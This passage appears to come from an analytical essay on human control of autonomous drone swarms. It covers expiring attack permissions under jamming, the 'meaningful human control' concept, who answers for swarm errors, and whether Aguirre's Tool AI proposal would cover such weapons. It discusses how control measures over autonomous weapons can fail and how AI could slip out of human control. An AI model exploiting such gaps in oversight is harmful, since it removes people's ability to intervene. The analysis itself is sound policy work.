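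Alternatively, the permission to attack could expire unless the commander's station renews it. Suppose the station sends a renewal every ten seconds and jamming blocks half of them at random. If each renewal lasts 30 seconds, the chance that a drone misses three in a row and loses its permission is 12.5%. If each lasts a minute, the drone has to miss six in a row, and the chance falls to about 1.6%. The longer period keeps the swarm useful under patchy jamming, but a drone that has lost contact completely can keep hunting for up to a minute and fly 1.2 kilometres in that time.

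Expiry is probably the most reliable of these remedies, since it needs only a clock and works when the radio doesn't. But an enemy with a good jammer can then disarm the swarm by blocking renewals, so an army that bought drones to fight through jamming will be tempted to let the permission last for hours. If the station sends renewals automatically, they show only that the radio works, and the commander may not be watching. Making the commander press a button each time would help, but anyone who has to press the same button every minute will soon do it without thinking. Expiring permissions are common in computing, but the demonstrations at Fort Campbell and Camp Blanding offer no evidence of how well they would work in a swarm under attack.

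Ekelhof and Persi Paoli leave open how long people should trust a swarm when they can't intervene. They could reasonably trust the mapping swarm until its batteries run low. For marked trucks, they should trust the swarm no longer than the commander's information stays accurate. For a swarm hunting tanks near civilians, even a minute may be too long.

### What "meaningful human control" means

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and the ICRC examined what type and degree of human control armies need in practice (SIPRI 2020). "Meaningful human control" is a popular answer, but Verbruggen found that the term could refer to a person's place in or on the loop, the stages at which people can intervene, a way of preserving legal responsibility, or a design principle.

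Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define meaningful human control precisely. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. According to this theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to do it, so they fail the first condition. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second.

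Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who act through machines. They set two conditions:

- tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons;
- tracing, which means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

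Tracking requires more than hitting the right targets. A swarm that had learned to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them might hit every target correctly in a trial, then attack a tractor because it was surrounded by similar mud. The swarm must also respond to changing facts. If a tank's crew surrenders, the swarm must either recognise the surrender on its own or receive an order to call off the attack.

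Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can have control from a distance, through earlier decisions, without always approving each attack shortly before it happens. But they don't think following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough, because a commander could do that without understanding the weapon. In 2018 they judged that robots couldn't yet make the necessary distinctions on a chaotic battlefield. One remedy is to simplify the surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might be under control in a separate lane, and by the same logic a swarm that can't reliably tell tanks from tractors might be under control in an empty desert.

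By these conditions, the mapping swarm can easily be under meaningful human control, and so can the swarm with marked trucks, as long as the marks are accurate. The tank hunters may respond to the commander's reason for destroying tanks but not to the reasons for sparing one. Human control of them is good enough only where such reasons are unlikely to arise, or where someone has shown that the drones can recognise them.

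The theory doesn't settle how reliable the tracking must be or whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about both. The theory also allows that a deliberate war crime can be under meaningful human control. That seems right, because control helps determine who is to blame, and whether the act was wrong is a separate judgement. An ICRC blog post (2018) adds that agreement on meaningful human control might settle some questions of legal accountability, but not the ethical question of whether people keep enough agency to make moral decisions.

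### Who answers for the swarm?

Even when everyone means well, there may be nobody who both understands a weapon and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

An engineer might know that the tank-hunting swarm's software confuses snow-covered tractors with tanks, while the commander has seen only an excellent score from a summer trial. If the swarm then destroys a tractor in January, a court may be able to blame the commander, who gave the order. Verbruggen questions whether it is fair to blame someone who was struggling to control the weapon, and also thinks that using many machines at once can weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result.

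The commander may still be responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink and drive. A commander who launches a swarm without asking how engineers tested it has made a similar choice. This reasoning works only if the commander could have got a useful answer, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers have a duty to build systems that users can check. A log could later show which drone made the mistake and what its camera recorded, but not whether anyone had warned the commander about snow.

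Some of the responsibility also belongs to the commander's superiors. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite the view that many civilian deaths in war may have organisational causes, beyond the person who pulls the trigger. If an army gives one tired commander a hundred armed drones and a short training course, the officers who approved that arrangement should answer for it too.

### Would a tools-only rule allow these swarms?

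Some people want to confine AI in general to tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments prevent companies from building AI that combines great autonomy, great generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants companies to develop "Tool AI" instead, which would increase what people can do while staying under guaranteed control. Tool AI can include "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so a machine can count as a tool without waiting for a person at every step.

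The mapping swarm and the swarm with marked trucks could fit this definition, although "guaranteed" control is a high standard for anything that depends on a radio. The tank-hunting swarm is harder to place. It is highly autonomous but very narrow, since it can only find and attack tanks. Aguirre puts self-driving cars in a similar position. They would face their usual regulation, but not the extra liability Aguirre wants for systems with all three dangerous properties. So the tank-hunting swarm would escape the proposal's strictest rules, even though it does worst on the four tests. Its narrowness still might not make it Tool AI, because nobody controls it after the link fails.

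This mismatch arises because Aguirre's proposal is mainly about AI that could replace people in most kinds of work or escape human control altogether, and a drone that recognises only tanks can't do either. But a swarm could move closer to that danger if an army put a large language model in charge of it. A model that interprets orders, plans missions and revises them is much more general than software that recognises tanks. If it could also choose targets without asking, it would be more autonomous. That gives some support to limits like the one OpenAI described for the Pentagon's contest, which kept its technology out of targeting.

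Aguirre counts the exemption for military AI among the flaws of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, and doesn't treat military use as a reason for leniency. The Act regulates AI by risk and doesn't confine it to tools. But a tools-only law with the same exemption wouldn't cover an army's use of any of the three swarms, however carefully it defined a tool.
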